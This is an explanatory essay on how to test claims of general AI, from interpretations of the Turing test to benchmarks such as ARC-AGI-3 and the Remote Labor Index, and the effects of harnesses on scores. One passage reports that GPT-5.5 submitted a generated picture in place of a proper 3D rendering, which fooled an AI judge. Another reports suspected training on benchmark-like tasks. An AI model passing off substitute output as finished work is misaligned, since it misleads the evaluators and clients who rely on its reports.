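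In *The Status and Future of the Turing Test* (2001), the philosopher James Moor defends the Turing test as an inductive test, not a definition of intelligence. He bases his case on how we judge other people. We can't observe their thinking, but we explain what they do with a theory that includes their ability to think. Moor's earlier paper, *An Analysis of the Turing Test* (1976), argued that we could come to know about a computer's thinking in the same way. Such a conclusion can be revised, as in Moor's example of a machine that passes a Turing test and then turns out to have been remotely controlled by a hidden person.

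The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy broadly accepts Moor's view but objects that he seems to treat the test as a single event that a machine either passes or fails. It argues that each level of success should raise confidence by some amount, and that a run of bad sessions should lower it.

Turing treated success in his test as a sufficient but not a necessary condition for thinking. A thinking machine that refused on moral grounds to lie, for example, would lose as soon as someone asked whether it was a machine. Such a condition can't be a definition, and Turing said in a 1952 radio discussion, "I don't want to give a definition of thinking". But calling success sufficient is still a stronger claim than any Moor defends. If success guaranteed thinking, one could deduce that a successful machine thinks, and discovering hidden remote control would show only that the machine hadn't been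 the one playing.

In *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications* (2020), the philosopher Diane Proudfoot argues that both the definitional and the inductive readings misunderstand Turing. She draws on a report he wrote in 1948. In a section called "Intelligence as an emotional concept", Turing wrote that whether we judge something to be behaving intelligently depends as much on our own "state of mind and training" as on what the thing is like. One person might see intelligence where another, who has worked out the rules behind the behaviour, does not. Turing then described an early version of the imitation game, in which a weak chess player faces either another weak player or a person carrying out a chess program with pencil and paper, and may find it hard to tell which.

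Proudfoot concludes that Turing thought of intelligence somewhat as many philosophers think of colour. On their view, a thing is red if it looks red to normal observers in normal conditions. Proudfoot's later paper, *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'* (2022), proposes similarly that a computer is intelligent if, in the actual world, it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an unrestricted imitation game. "In the actual world" excludes machines that are merely imaginable, such as one with an impossibly large lookup table. This reading explains why Turing's game involves deception and a human judge, rather than just a set of problems for the machine to solve. It also fits his agreement, in the 1952 discussion, that nobody should examine the machine's methods and criticise them.

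Proudfoot argues in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* that if intelligence is an emotional concept, there is no observer-independent fact about it for a test to provide evidence of. If Proudfoot is right, Moor is looking for evidence of something that doesn't exist. However, Turing's 1948 passage is about when we *regard* something as intelligent, and he could have meant that our reactions are sometimes mistaken. Proudfoot replies that the interrogator's reaction is what counts in the imitation game. This is somewhat persuasive as an account of the game, but it doesn't seem to settle what Turing thought intelligence was.

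Even on Proudfoot's reading, a tester needs induction to infer from the reactions of ten interrogators how an average interrogator would react. The dispute matters less for a claim like the one about Larch, because whether Larch can prepare a correct tax return doesn't depend on whether it seems intelligent to anybody.

### Why certainty is out of reach

If Larch completes all 200 tasks in the sample, that doesn't show that it can do every task in the range. Even if it would fail 1.5 per cent of the tasks in the range, it would still have about a 5 per cent chance of a perfect score. A larger sample would lower the failure rate that the tester can't reasonably rule out, but no finite sample could reduce it to zero.

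Bayes' rule leads to the same conclusion. A probability of 1 corresponds to infinite odds, and multiplying finite odds by a finite series of finite Bayes factors never makes them infinite. With the numbers used earlier, five independent passes raise the probability from 0.5 to about 0.996, and ten raise it to about 0.99998. Only a result that could not occur unless the system was generally intelligent would raise it to exactly 1. To identify such a result, the tester would already need to know that only generally intelligent systems can pass, and no score supports that premise.

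All this assumes that the tester can sample at random from the whole range of tasks. For Larch, the range is fairly definite. But general intelligence covers an open-ended range, including tasks that nobody has invented yet, so a tester can't sample at random from all of it. In 1980, nobody could have set the task of using the web to check whether a photograph is genuine. As Reynolds puts it, the word "general" invites a conclusion that goes beyond any fixed set of tasks. A tester can still make the conclusion very probable by setting many different kinds of task, especially ones that seem likely to expose a weakness. But part of the support will always come from a judgment that the untested tasks resemble the tested ones in the ways that matter.

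A failure can sometimes be more decisive than a success. If someone claims that a system can do every cognitive task a typical adult can, one clear and repeatable failure refutes the claim, provided that the auxiliary assumptions hold. A claim that the system can do most of these tasks is consistent with many failures, so evidence against it has to be statistical too.

### The argument that generality is undecidable

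In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar argues that no computer program could reliably identify which systems are AGI, even after someone has specified the tasks, their frequencies, the performance measure and the resource budget. This is a stronger claim than saying that tests leave some doubt.

In computer science, a yes-or-no question is decidable if some program always finishes with the correct answer. Majumdar's theorem is that "is this agent an AGI?" is undecidable for a program given a description of the agent, such as its code. The theorem requires that agents and tasks have finite descriptions and that a program can simulate an agent at work on a task. It also requires that being an AGI depends only on how an agent behaves, not on how its code is written, and that some agents are AGI and others are not.

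The proof relies on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It states that no program can determine, for every program, whether what that program computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none does. The idea goes back to Turing, who proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. The same idea applies to AGI because, for any program $P$, one can build an agent that first runs $P$ and then, if $P$ stops, behaves exactly like some known AGI. If $P$ runs forever, the agent never does anything, so it is not an AGI. A program that could always identify AGI could therefore determine whether any given $P$ stops, which Turing showed to be impossible.

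The resource budget is a problem for this argument. Majumdar considers only agents that keep within a budget, which can include a time limit, and an agent that might run $P$ forever breaks any such limit. If every agent has to finish within a fixed number of steps, a program can run it for that many steps and check what it does. An agent can read and write only so many symbols in that time, so the number of possible behaviours is finite, though enormous. In principle, a program could list them all with the right verdict for each. Rice's theorem is about programs in general, including those that never stop, and doesn't carry over to agents with a strict time limit. Majumdar's conclusion would follow if there were no such limit, but practical claims of general intelligence normally include one, as the claim about Larch does.

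Even if the theorem held for every definition of AGI, it would show only that no single program gives the right verdict on every possible agent. Someone could still reach the right verdict on a particular agent, just as programmers can often prove that a particular program stops. The theorem would also allow a method that sometimes answers "don't know", or one that is right 99 per cent of the time. It also has little to do with generality. By the same reasoning, no program can determine, for every other program, whether it adds two numbers correctly, but we can still gather good evidence about whether a pocket calculator does.

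Majumdar also states a theorem that bears more directly on behavioural tests. According to this theorem, for any number of tests and any rule for judging the results, there are two mixes of tasks that the rule can't reliably tell apart, even though the agent counts as an AGI on one and not on the other. The printed proof doesn't establish this, because it compares a mix on which the agent never fails with one on which it fails slightly more often than the definition allows. If the definition allows failure on 10 per cent of tasks and the agent fails on 11 per cent, the chance of seeing no failures in 200 random tasks is less than one in a billion, so a tester could easily tell these two mixes apart.

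A better choice of mixes would save much of the conclusion. A tester would need roughly 240,000 tasks to distinguish an agent that succeeds on 90.1 per cent of tasks from one that succeeds on 89.9 per cent and be right about 95 per cent of the time in either case. Distinguishing 95 per cent from 80 per cent with the same reliability takes fewer than a hundred tasks.

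## Choosing the tests: benchmarks and criteria proposed for generality

A hundred tasks can be enough to tell a very capable system from a fairly capable one, but only if the tester draws them from the whole range that the claim covers. Nobody has a list of all cognitive tasks, so test designers pick something narrower, such as conversation, unfamiliar games or paid work, and argue that success there is a sign of wider ability. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reviews more than a dozen such proposals and concludes that researchers have no generally accepted test for AGI. The choice among them depends on what each one samples and what a pass would be evidence of.

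### Conversation

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran Turing's imitation game with recent language models. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website where researchers hire participants. Each interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and an AI system at the same time on a split screen. Both tried to convince the interrogator that they were human. After five minutes, the interrogator had to decide which one was human.

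Some of the models were given only minimal instructions and some background information. Others were also told to adopt the persona of a shy 19-year-old who likes video games, types very short replies with some slang and doesn't pretend to know much. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators weren't just guessing. They analysed 1,023 games.

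| System | Instructions | Games in which the interrogator took it for the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Minimal | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Minimal | 36% |
| ELIZA | None (fixed rules) | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Minimal | 21% |

A system passed if interrogators picked out the human no more often than chance. With the persona, GPT-4.5 did better than this required, as interrogators picked out the human only 27 per cent of the time. Turing had predicted that they would be right no more than 70 per cent of the time after five minutes.

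The same results are a reason to doubt that the game, played this way, measures intelligence. GPT-4.5's success rate doubled when it was instructed to write less and seem less knowledgeable, though its abilities were the same. ELIZA did about as well as GPT-4o, which is far more capable, and some interrogators judged ELIZA human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Those who judged a player human because it didn't know something were more likely than most to be right.

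Jones and Bergen reply that superficial tricks can't fully explain a win, since a system wins only by seeming more human than an actual person. This is only partly convincing, because an interrogator who judges by style can find the machine's style more human than the person's. Jones and Bergen accept that the game tests "humanlikeness" and is at most an indirect test of intelligence, and they suggest longer games, expert interrogators and rewards for correct answers. A pass under those conditions would be much closer to passing the oral examination Turing had in mind.

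### Learning unfamiliar tasks

Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks leave out language and specialist knowledge. They rely only on what he calls core knowledge, such as the ideas that objects persist when they move and that some things act with a purpose. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop founded, now runs the series and has changed it twice.

Each task in ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, the second grid is made by applying a rule to the first, such as filling in every enclosed shape. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, kept this format but used rules with several steps. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 task and about 300 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-2 task.

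In March 2026, ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small games, which *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes as the first major change of format since the series began. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven kinds of action, including clicking on a cell and undoing a move. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or how to win. The early levels are easy enough to teach the basics, and later levels combine what the player has learnt.

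The score depends on how many actions a system needs, because Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in learning. For each level, it is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

Here $a$ is the number of actions the system took and $h$ is the human baseline, roughly the median for people who completed the level. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 per cent for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 per cent. Later levels have more weight, and a system gets nothing for levels it doesn't complete. The pass mark is human efficiency, averaged over all the private games.

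This formula combines efficiency and completion, which a tester may want to measure separately. Suppose a game has five levels, with weights of 1 to 5. A system that completes all of them with twice the baseline number of actions scores 25 per cent. One that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 40 per cent. The second system scores higher but can't finish the game, so a tester should also look at how many games each system completed.

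The foundation tested every game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two of them completed all its levels. Many games had six or more successful players. The claim that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games therefore means that some people solved each one, not that a typical person could solve them all. The baseline also leaves out people who gave up or ran out of time, so it is somewhat higher than the average performance of everyone who tried.

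Twenty-five of the 135 games are public. Another 55 are for testing commercial models, which carries a small risk of a leak because the games must be sent to the companies' servers. The last 55 are for the foundation's own competition, and very few partners have access to them. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 also had private tasks, but these closely resembled the public ones. A developer could generate millions of similar tasks and train a model on them, and the foundation believes that this happened, intentionally or not. One sign was that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the ARC colour code in its reasoning, in which 3 stands for green and 6 for magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor any colours.

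For this reason, the private games in ARC-AGI-3 were designed to work differently from the public ones. The designers also tried to make all the games differ from one another. They considered two games probably too alike if one program could solve both and still be less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. They also rejected levels that a player pressing buttons at random would solve more than once in 10,000 attempts.

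The best models scored below 1 per cent when the benchmark came out. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and manages its memory and tools. The foundation had said at the launch that saturation, the point at which the best systems score close to the maximum, would not be "proof of achieving AGI". ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* repeats this and adds that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The caveat also follows from this definition, because small games on a grid cover only a narrow range of human skills, however unfamiliar each game is.

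### A battery modelled on human ability tests

*A Definition of AGI*, which takes a well-educated adult as its standard, covers a much wider range of abilities. It borrows from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists developed from a century of statistical work on human test scores. Hendrycks and his co-authors divide cognition into ten domains worth up to 10 points each, and they count a system that scores all 100 as an AGI.

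| Domain | Example of an ability it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Knowing basic science and history | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solving problems in algebra | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Inferring an unstated rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Keeping track of a changing list | 2 | 4 |
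| Long-term memory storage | Remembering a story it has recently heard | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Noticing what is wrong with a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Keeping to a musical beat | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reacting quickly to a signal | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

One physics question asks for the net force on a 2 kg object moving at a constant 3 metres per second. The answer is zero, because the object isn't accelerating. A system that multiplied the two numbers would answer 6. Science is one of five equal parts of general knowledge, which is worth 10 of the 100 points, so all the science questions together count for only 2 points.

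The totals are out of date, because developers have released several generations of models since GPT-5. The scores for each ability are more informative than the total. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories, a weakness that few people would have guessed from its examination results. Hendrycks and his co-authors weighted the abilities equally to reward breadth, so quick reactions count for as much as reasoning, and it is debatable whether such different scores should be added together at all. A system that could not store new memories could score 90, though it would still fail because the pass mark is 100.

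That pass mark may be higher than the definition suggests. The sample for general knowledge includes questions on the shape of a sulphur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the use of contrapposto (a pose with the weight on one leg) in ancient sculpture. Many well-educated adults would miss at least one of these three.

The framework specifies abilities and sample tasks. Testers mark the answers by hand and use the best tests available at the time. They can write fresh questions, so a developer can't simply train a system on the answers, but two testers may give the same system different scores. Hendrycks and his co-authors exclude physical skills and specialised professional know-how, and they don't offer the score as a prediction of which jobs AI will automate.

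### Paid work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 projects that professionals had already completed, most of them from freelancers on the website Upwork. Each comes with a client's brief, any files needed for the work and the professional's finished version. One project was to make a new 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone, and another was to make a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

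Three trained evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's as satisfying the brief at least as well. Mazeika and colleagues had tried detailed marking schemes, but found that a design could meet every requirement and still look amateurish. The main score, the automation rate, is the percentage of projects on which the AI succeeds, and it has no pass mark.

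The evaluators agreed 94.4 per cent of the time, but this is weaker evidence that they judged reliably than it seems, because almost all the AI work was bad. Two evaluators who each rejected 97.5 per cent of projects at random would agree about 95 per cent of the time. Agreement will be better evidence of reliability when systems succeed on a larger share of projects, though Mazeika and colleagues expect the agreement rate to fall as the AI work becomes more complex.

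The best score rose from one project in 40 to about two in five in a little over a year. In October 2025, the best system, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. In mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and the results table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists its score as 41.3 per cent.

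Changes in the testing conditions account for some of this. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the original tests allowed each system $30 of computing per project. For the mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety allowed $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and up to 24 hours. It also supplied more than 30 professional applications and added a second AI agent to criticise the work before submission. These changes give a better idea of what the newer models can do, but they make the scores harder to compare with those of 2025.

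Mazeika and colleagues excluded physical work and projects that involve talking to clients or working in a team, and they warn that a system scoring 100 per cent might still do worse than people at such work. They also argue that an AI that could automate all current remote work, without having been trained specifically for the test, would probably have many of the general cognitive skills that let people learn new jobs. This is plausible, though it is hard to check whether an AI has had such training.

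Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, raise a different problem. The projects come with clear instructions and all the necessary files, while in most jobs workers must find out what needs doing and collect the information themselves. They conclude that high scores would not mean that AI could take over whole digital professions. Their employer, the research group Epoch AI, has since tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found that the best models met about two-thirds of the marking criteria. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports tests in which none of six models reached the standard Epoch expects of an employee. One organisation's work is a small sample, but the results support Brand and Burnham's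 point that clearly specified projects are an easier test than a job.

### Criteria fixed in advance

Critics of AI often face the complaint that they change their standards whenever a system meets them. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long been sceptical of language models, and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, avoided this by agreeing on ten tasks in advance, as the terms of a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. The tasks are:

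- following the plot of a new film and answering questions about it
- doing the same for a new novel
- writing short biographies without inventing facts
- writing persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- learning the basics of almost any new video game within hours
- writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- translating published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check
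- writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize
- writing a screenplay good enough for an Oscar
- making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize

AGI Society reports that Marcus and Brundage would count success at eight or more of the ten tasks as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Three of the tasks call for prize-winning work, so a system has to manage at least one of those to pass. Hardly any human could do that, let alone the rest of the list as well. A pass would therefore be impressive, but a system that matched an ordinary adult at every cognitive task could still fail.

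The list has other weaknesses as a test. People can disagree about whether a book deserves a Pulitzer Prize, so the verdict depends on who judges it. Ten tasks are also a very small sample, and developers know what they are, although using new films and novels prevents a system from memorising the answers. Anyone using the list to assess a particular system should require that system to do all eight tasks itself, because eight specialised systems that each did one task would not amount to a general system.

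Three older proposals use tasks that people already do. In the coffee test, which the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested, a robot has to enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. In the robot student test, a machine has to enrol at a university, take the same classes as people and earn a degree. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an employment test, which measures progress by the share of ordinary human jobs that AI systems can do. The coffee test depends heavily on physical skill, so it doesn't suit a claim about cognitive tasks. A degree requires a wide range of cognitive work, but it mostly tests knowledge that language models' training data covers at length. Nilsson's test is the broadest of the three and would also take the longest, since an employer may need months to find out whether someone can do a job.

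### A test derived from theory

Nobody can calculate a system's universal intelligence as Legg and Hutter define it, but José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe adapted the idea into a test that could in principle be run, the anytime universal intelligence test. A computer generates a series of interactive environments, and the agent has to find out which actions bring rewards. The environments are ranked by complexity, using a measure that can be calculated because it takes account of a program's running time as well as its length.

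The test becomes harder when the agent does well and easier when it does badly, so the same procedure can suit a very simple program and a very capable one. It also allows for agents that work at different speeds. It has no pass mark. The tester can stop at any time and have an estimate of the agent's ability, and a longer test gives a better estimate.

Because the computer generates new environments for every test, there is no list of answers to leak. A developer who knew how the generator worked could still train a system on millions of environments like those in the test, as the ARC Prize Foundation believes happened with its puzzles. A more serious problem is that environments chosen for their mathematical simplicity may have little in common with the tasks people care about. A good score would support the claim that a system is intelligent in Legg and Hutter's sense, but it would be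 weak evidence that the system could run an office or explain a poem.

### Making the choice

| Test | What it samples | Pass mark | What a pass would support | What its makers say about its limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation game, as Jones and Bergen ran it | Five-minute text conversations | Interrogators do no better than chance | The system can pass for a person in a short chat | It tests humanlikeness, and intelligence at most indirectly |
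| ARC-AGI-3 | Unfamiliar games without instructions | Average human efficiency on private games | The system learns new rules and goals as efficiently as people do, in this format | Saturation is not proof of AGI |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Ten domains of human cognitive ability | 100 per cent | The system has the main cognitive abilities of a well-educated adult | It leaves out physical skills and professional know-how |
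| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects done on a computer | None | A high score would show that the system can do many kinds of well-specified paid work | It excludes teamwork and contact with clients |
| Marcus-Brundage tasks | Ten demanding tasks | Eight of ten | The system is very able in several unrelated fields | Success would be strong evidence of generality |
| Anytime universal intelligence test | Computer-generated environments | None | A high score would show that the system can learn to earn rewards in many simple environments | Any score is an estimate that more testing can improve |

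No test in the table covers all cognitive tasks, so a tester who wants breadth will need several, and they should differ in more than subject. The Remote Labor Index covers 23 categories of freelance work, but every project starts with a written brief. A second set of such projects would extend the sample without showing whether a system can cope when nobody tells it what to do. ARC-AGI-3 tests that, though only in games. Success at both tests would be better evidence than success at either alone, because a shortcut that works for one probably won't work for the other.

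Test tasks most need to be novel when the claim is about learning, as it is under Chollet's definition. A system can finish a freelance project using skills its developers trained it in. Its client has no reason to mind, but the result is weak evidence that the system can learn.

Keeping the questions secret prevents a system from memorising answers, but it doesn't stop a developer from training it on thousands of similar questions. ARC-AGI-3 addresses this by making its private games unlike its public ones. The Remote Labor Index also keeps 230 of its 240 projects private, but a developer could commission as much freelance work as it liked for training. The resulting system might be very useful, but its score would be less informative about other kinds of work.

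Good tests can take a lot of money or labour to run. ARC Prize spent between about $17,000 and $50,000 on each run of GPT-6 Astra, depending on the settings. For the Remote Labor Index, three evaluators judge each project at an average of 11 minutes per judgment, so marking 240 projects takes nearly 140 hours of work in total. The Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge, which would be cheaper, but it gave GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9 per cent, compared with 6.25 per cent from human evaluators. For one project, GPT-5.5 had supplied an attractive picture from an image generator in place of a proper rendering of its 3D model, and a judge can catch that only by opening the 3D model. The AI judge ranked the systems in nearly the right order, however, so it may be good enough for a tester who only wants to know which of two systems is better.

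The human baseline has to match the claim as well. The claim about Larch compares it with the median adult who has the relevant skill. The Remote Labor Index comes fairly close, because it compares each piece of work with that of a professional someone would pay to do it. ARC-AGI-3 compares a system with people who completed a level, which is reasonable for a game that needs no special skill. Neither covers the tasks at home and in education that the claim includes, so Larch's tester would have to write some and try them out on people. The tester would also have to keep to the claim's limit of £50 per task. Fable 5's budget of $150 per project would exceed that limit.

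## Running the test: setup, human comparison and failed attempts

Besides setting the £50 limit, Larch's tester has to decide which version to test, what tools it may use, how much it can remember from one step to the next, how long it may reason and how many attempts it gets. Any of these can change the score. On ARC-AGI-3, the set of small games without instructions, GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

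### One model, two harnesses

Both scores come from ARC Prize, which ran Astra on the 55 private games it uses for commercial models. With the Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes in its replies and loses its private reasoning after every move. The Provider Adapter harness uses two features that OpenAI offers to all developers using its models. One preserves the reasoning between moves, and the other, which OpenAI calls compaction, replaces the record with a summary when it grows too long. ARC Prize tested six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it replies.

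| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

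Astra scored higher and cost less with the Provider Adapter at every level of effort. TNW pointed out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that even with effort set to "none", the score with the Provider Adapter was 34 points above the best score with the Standard harness.

Smaller differences in the table may be chance. Under its testing policy, ARC Prize does only one run at each setting. One game is worth 1.8 points, so the gap between 98.4 and 99.9 per cent is less than one game. A single run at each setting isn't enough to tell whether Astra really does better with no reasoning effort than with low effort. The same policy limits spending to $10,000 per run, and all 12 of these runs exceeded that limit. A tester who makes an exception like this should report it, because other models might also have done better with more money. The run that scored 99.9 per cent cost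 about $342 a game, far above the limit in the claim about Larch.

A full report of that result would read something like this:

GPT-6 Astra, at high reasoning effort, scored 99.9 per cent on the 55 semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3, in one run that cost $18,817. The model had no added tools, and the Provider Adapter harness preserved its reasoning between moves.

In its launch announcement, OpenAI credited the 99.9 per cent to "Astra" without mentioning a harness in that sentence. Journalists then compared it with the 7.8 per cent that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had scored with the Standard harness. TNW, which had made the same comparison, later said that the like-for-like figures are 62.7 and 7.8 per cent, which is still a very large improvement.

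### Repeated runs and revised figures

OpenAI changed several other figures in the announcement after publishing it, and some of the changes favoured Anthropic's models. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies from the first day and later. Astra's hallucination rate, which measures how often it makes things up, went from 4.2 per cent to 2 per cent and back to 4.2. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8 to 78 per cent and then rose to 83. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a cybersecurity test rose from 5.5 to 11.5 per cent, and OpenAI said it might reverse this change because the higher figure came from an effort level that customers couldn't buy.

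OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few points with the exact version, harness and run, and that it was correcting its figures. The ARC-AGI-3 score also rose, from 98.6 per cent in a draft for journalists to 99.99 per cent in the live announcement. ARC Prize's own scores with the Provider Adapter were 98.6 per cent at max effort and 99.9 per cent at high effort, so OpenAI may have switched to the better setting. OpenAI explains in the announcement that scores are "the maximum at any effort", but the best of six runs will tend to be a lucky one, so readers need to know how many runs there were.

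Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that OpenAI's technical documentation didn't even give the number of questions in the hallucination test. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI thought last-minute changes were normal, but wanted companies to report what changed in the test whenever they revise a score.

Testers also have to decide which runs count. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks depended heavily on how it detected and treated certain runs. It is best to set rules for excluding or repeating runs before seeing any scores, and to publish them. Zeng, Wang and colleagues used a fixed rule in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. They ran Claude Opus 4.8 on the public games, gave every game on which it scored below 80 to a second model, Claude Fable 5, and kept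 the better score. Their 99 per cent therefore comes from two models with up to two attempts at each game, whereas ARC Prize's human testers got one attempt.

### Credit for the model or for the whole system

One view of Astra's two scores is that the better harness revealed an ability the model already had. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had argued the same about GPT-5.6 Sol. It reported that the official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game afresh every time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. A person who forgot all their reasoning after each move would also play badly. When OpenAI's researchers preserved the reasoning and turned on compaction, without changing the model, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per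 cent while producing a sixth as much output.

Others disagree and credit the model and harness together. TNW says that "an assembled system" scored 99.9 per cent, whereas OpenAI sells a model. Remembering what one has learnt is part of learning, and here other software did some of the remembering. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with only the notes it decides to write.

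This view is more persuasive when the harness contains a method for solving the problem. Zeng and colleagues' harness makes the model write out each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan moves. With that method and a second model to fall back on, they scored 99 per cent on the same public games where Opus 4.8 had scored 4.9 per cent in ARC Prize's test. Some of the credit must go to the people who thought of the method. A harness can also help with some games and not others. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, a harness that Duke University researchers built by working on three of the games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another.

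The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet rules out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that are open to every customer, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. He admits that companies may then be competing under different conditions.

Chollet's rule is sensible, and by that rule Astra's 99.9 per cent is a fair result, but the score doesn't show how much was due to Astra rather than the harness. GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3 per cent in the same harness. If preserved reasoning and compaction accounted for nearly all of Astra's success, Sol should have done nearly as well. The comparison is rough, because Sol played the public games and Astra the private ones, but Astra also did far better than Sol with the Standard harness. So the model matters a great deal,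 though Astra still needed the harness with preserved reasoning and compaction to get from 62.7 per cent to nearly 100.

Someone who credits the model can say that "GPT-6 Astra learns unfamiliar games as efficiently as people when it can keep its reasoning", and should expect this to hold in any harness that lets it keep its reasoning. Someone who credits the whole system can make the claim only for "GPT-6 Astra with the Provider Adapter harness", and has no particular reason to expect the same of Astra in a different harness. A tester could check by running Astra in several other general-purpose harnesses with memory. If it did well in all of them, naming only the model would be reasonable. Until someone does this, the longer name is safer because it is accurate on either view.

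The name matters even more when a claim draws on several tests. The same system has to do all the tests, as with the Marcus-Brundage tasks. If a model used a different harness for each test, no single configuration has passed them all.

### What a failed attempt shows

In spring 2026, every model ARC Prize tested on the private games scored below 1 per cent. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. ARC Prize's staff reviewed 160 recorded games and reasoning traces and attributed the low scores to the models' errors. They found that the models identified what a move did but not the rule behind it, mistook the games for familiar ones such as Tetris, or completed a level without learning from it.

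A few weeks later, ARC Prize found a fault in its own setup. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the instructions had led the GPT and Gemini models to reply with only a move, such as "ACTION1", so they had written no notes to carry forward. ARC Prize reworded the instructions but didn't retest the six models it had already scored, because that would have cost about $40,000. In July, OpenAI pointed out that the harness was also discarding its models' reasoning.

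A model that can't remember its reasoning may well complete a level without learning anything from it. The recordings of GPT-5.5 would therefore have looked much the same whether the model was unable to learn or just couldn't remember its reasoning. This is the Duhem problem again, since the failure counts against the model and the setup together.

A failure is much weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability if the test was set up badly. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can learn new games, and that a model without this ability would certainly fail the test. If the setup is so poor that even a capable model would fail nine times in ten, a failure lowers that probability only to about 47%. With a good setup, in which a capable model would fail one time in 20, a failure lowers it to about 5%.

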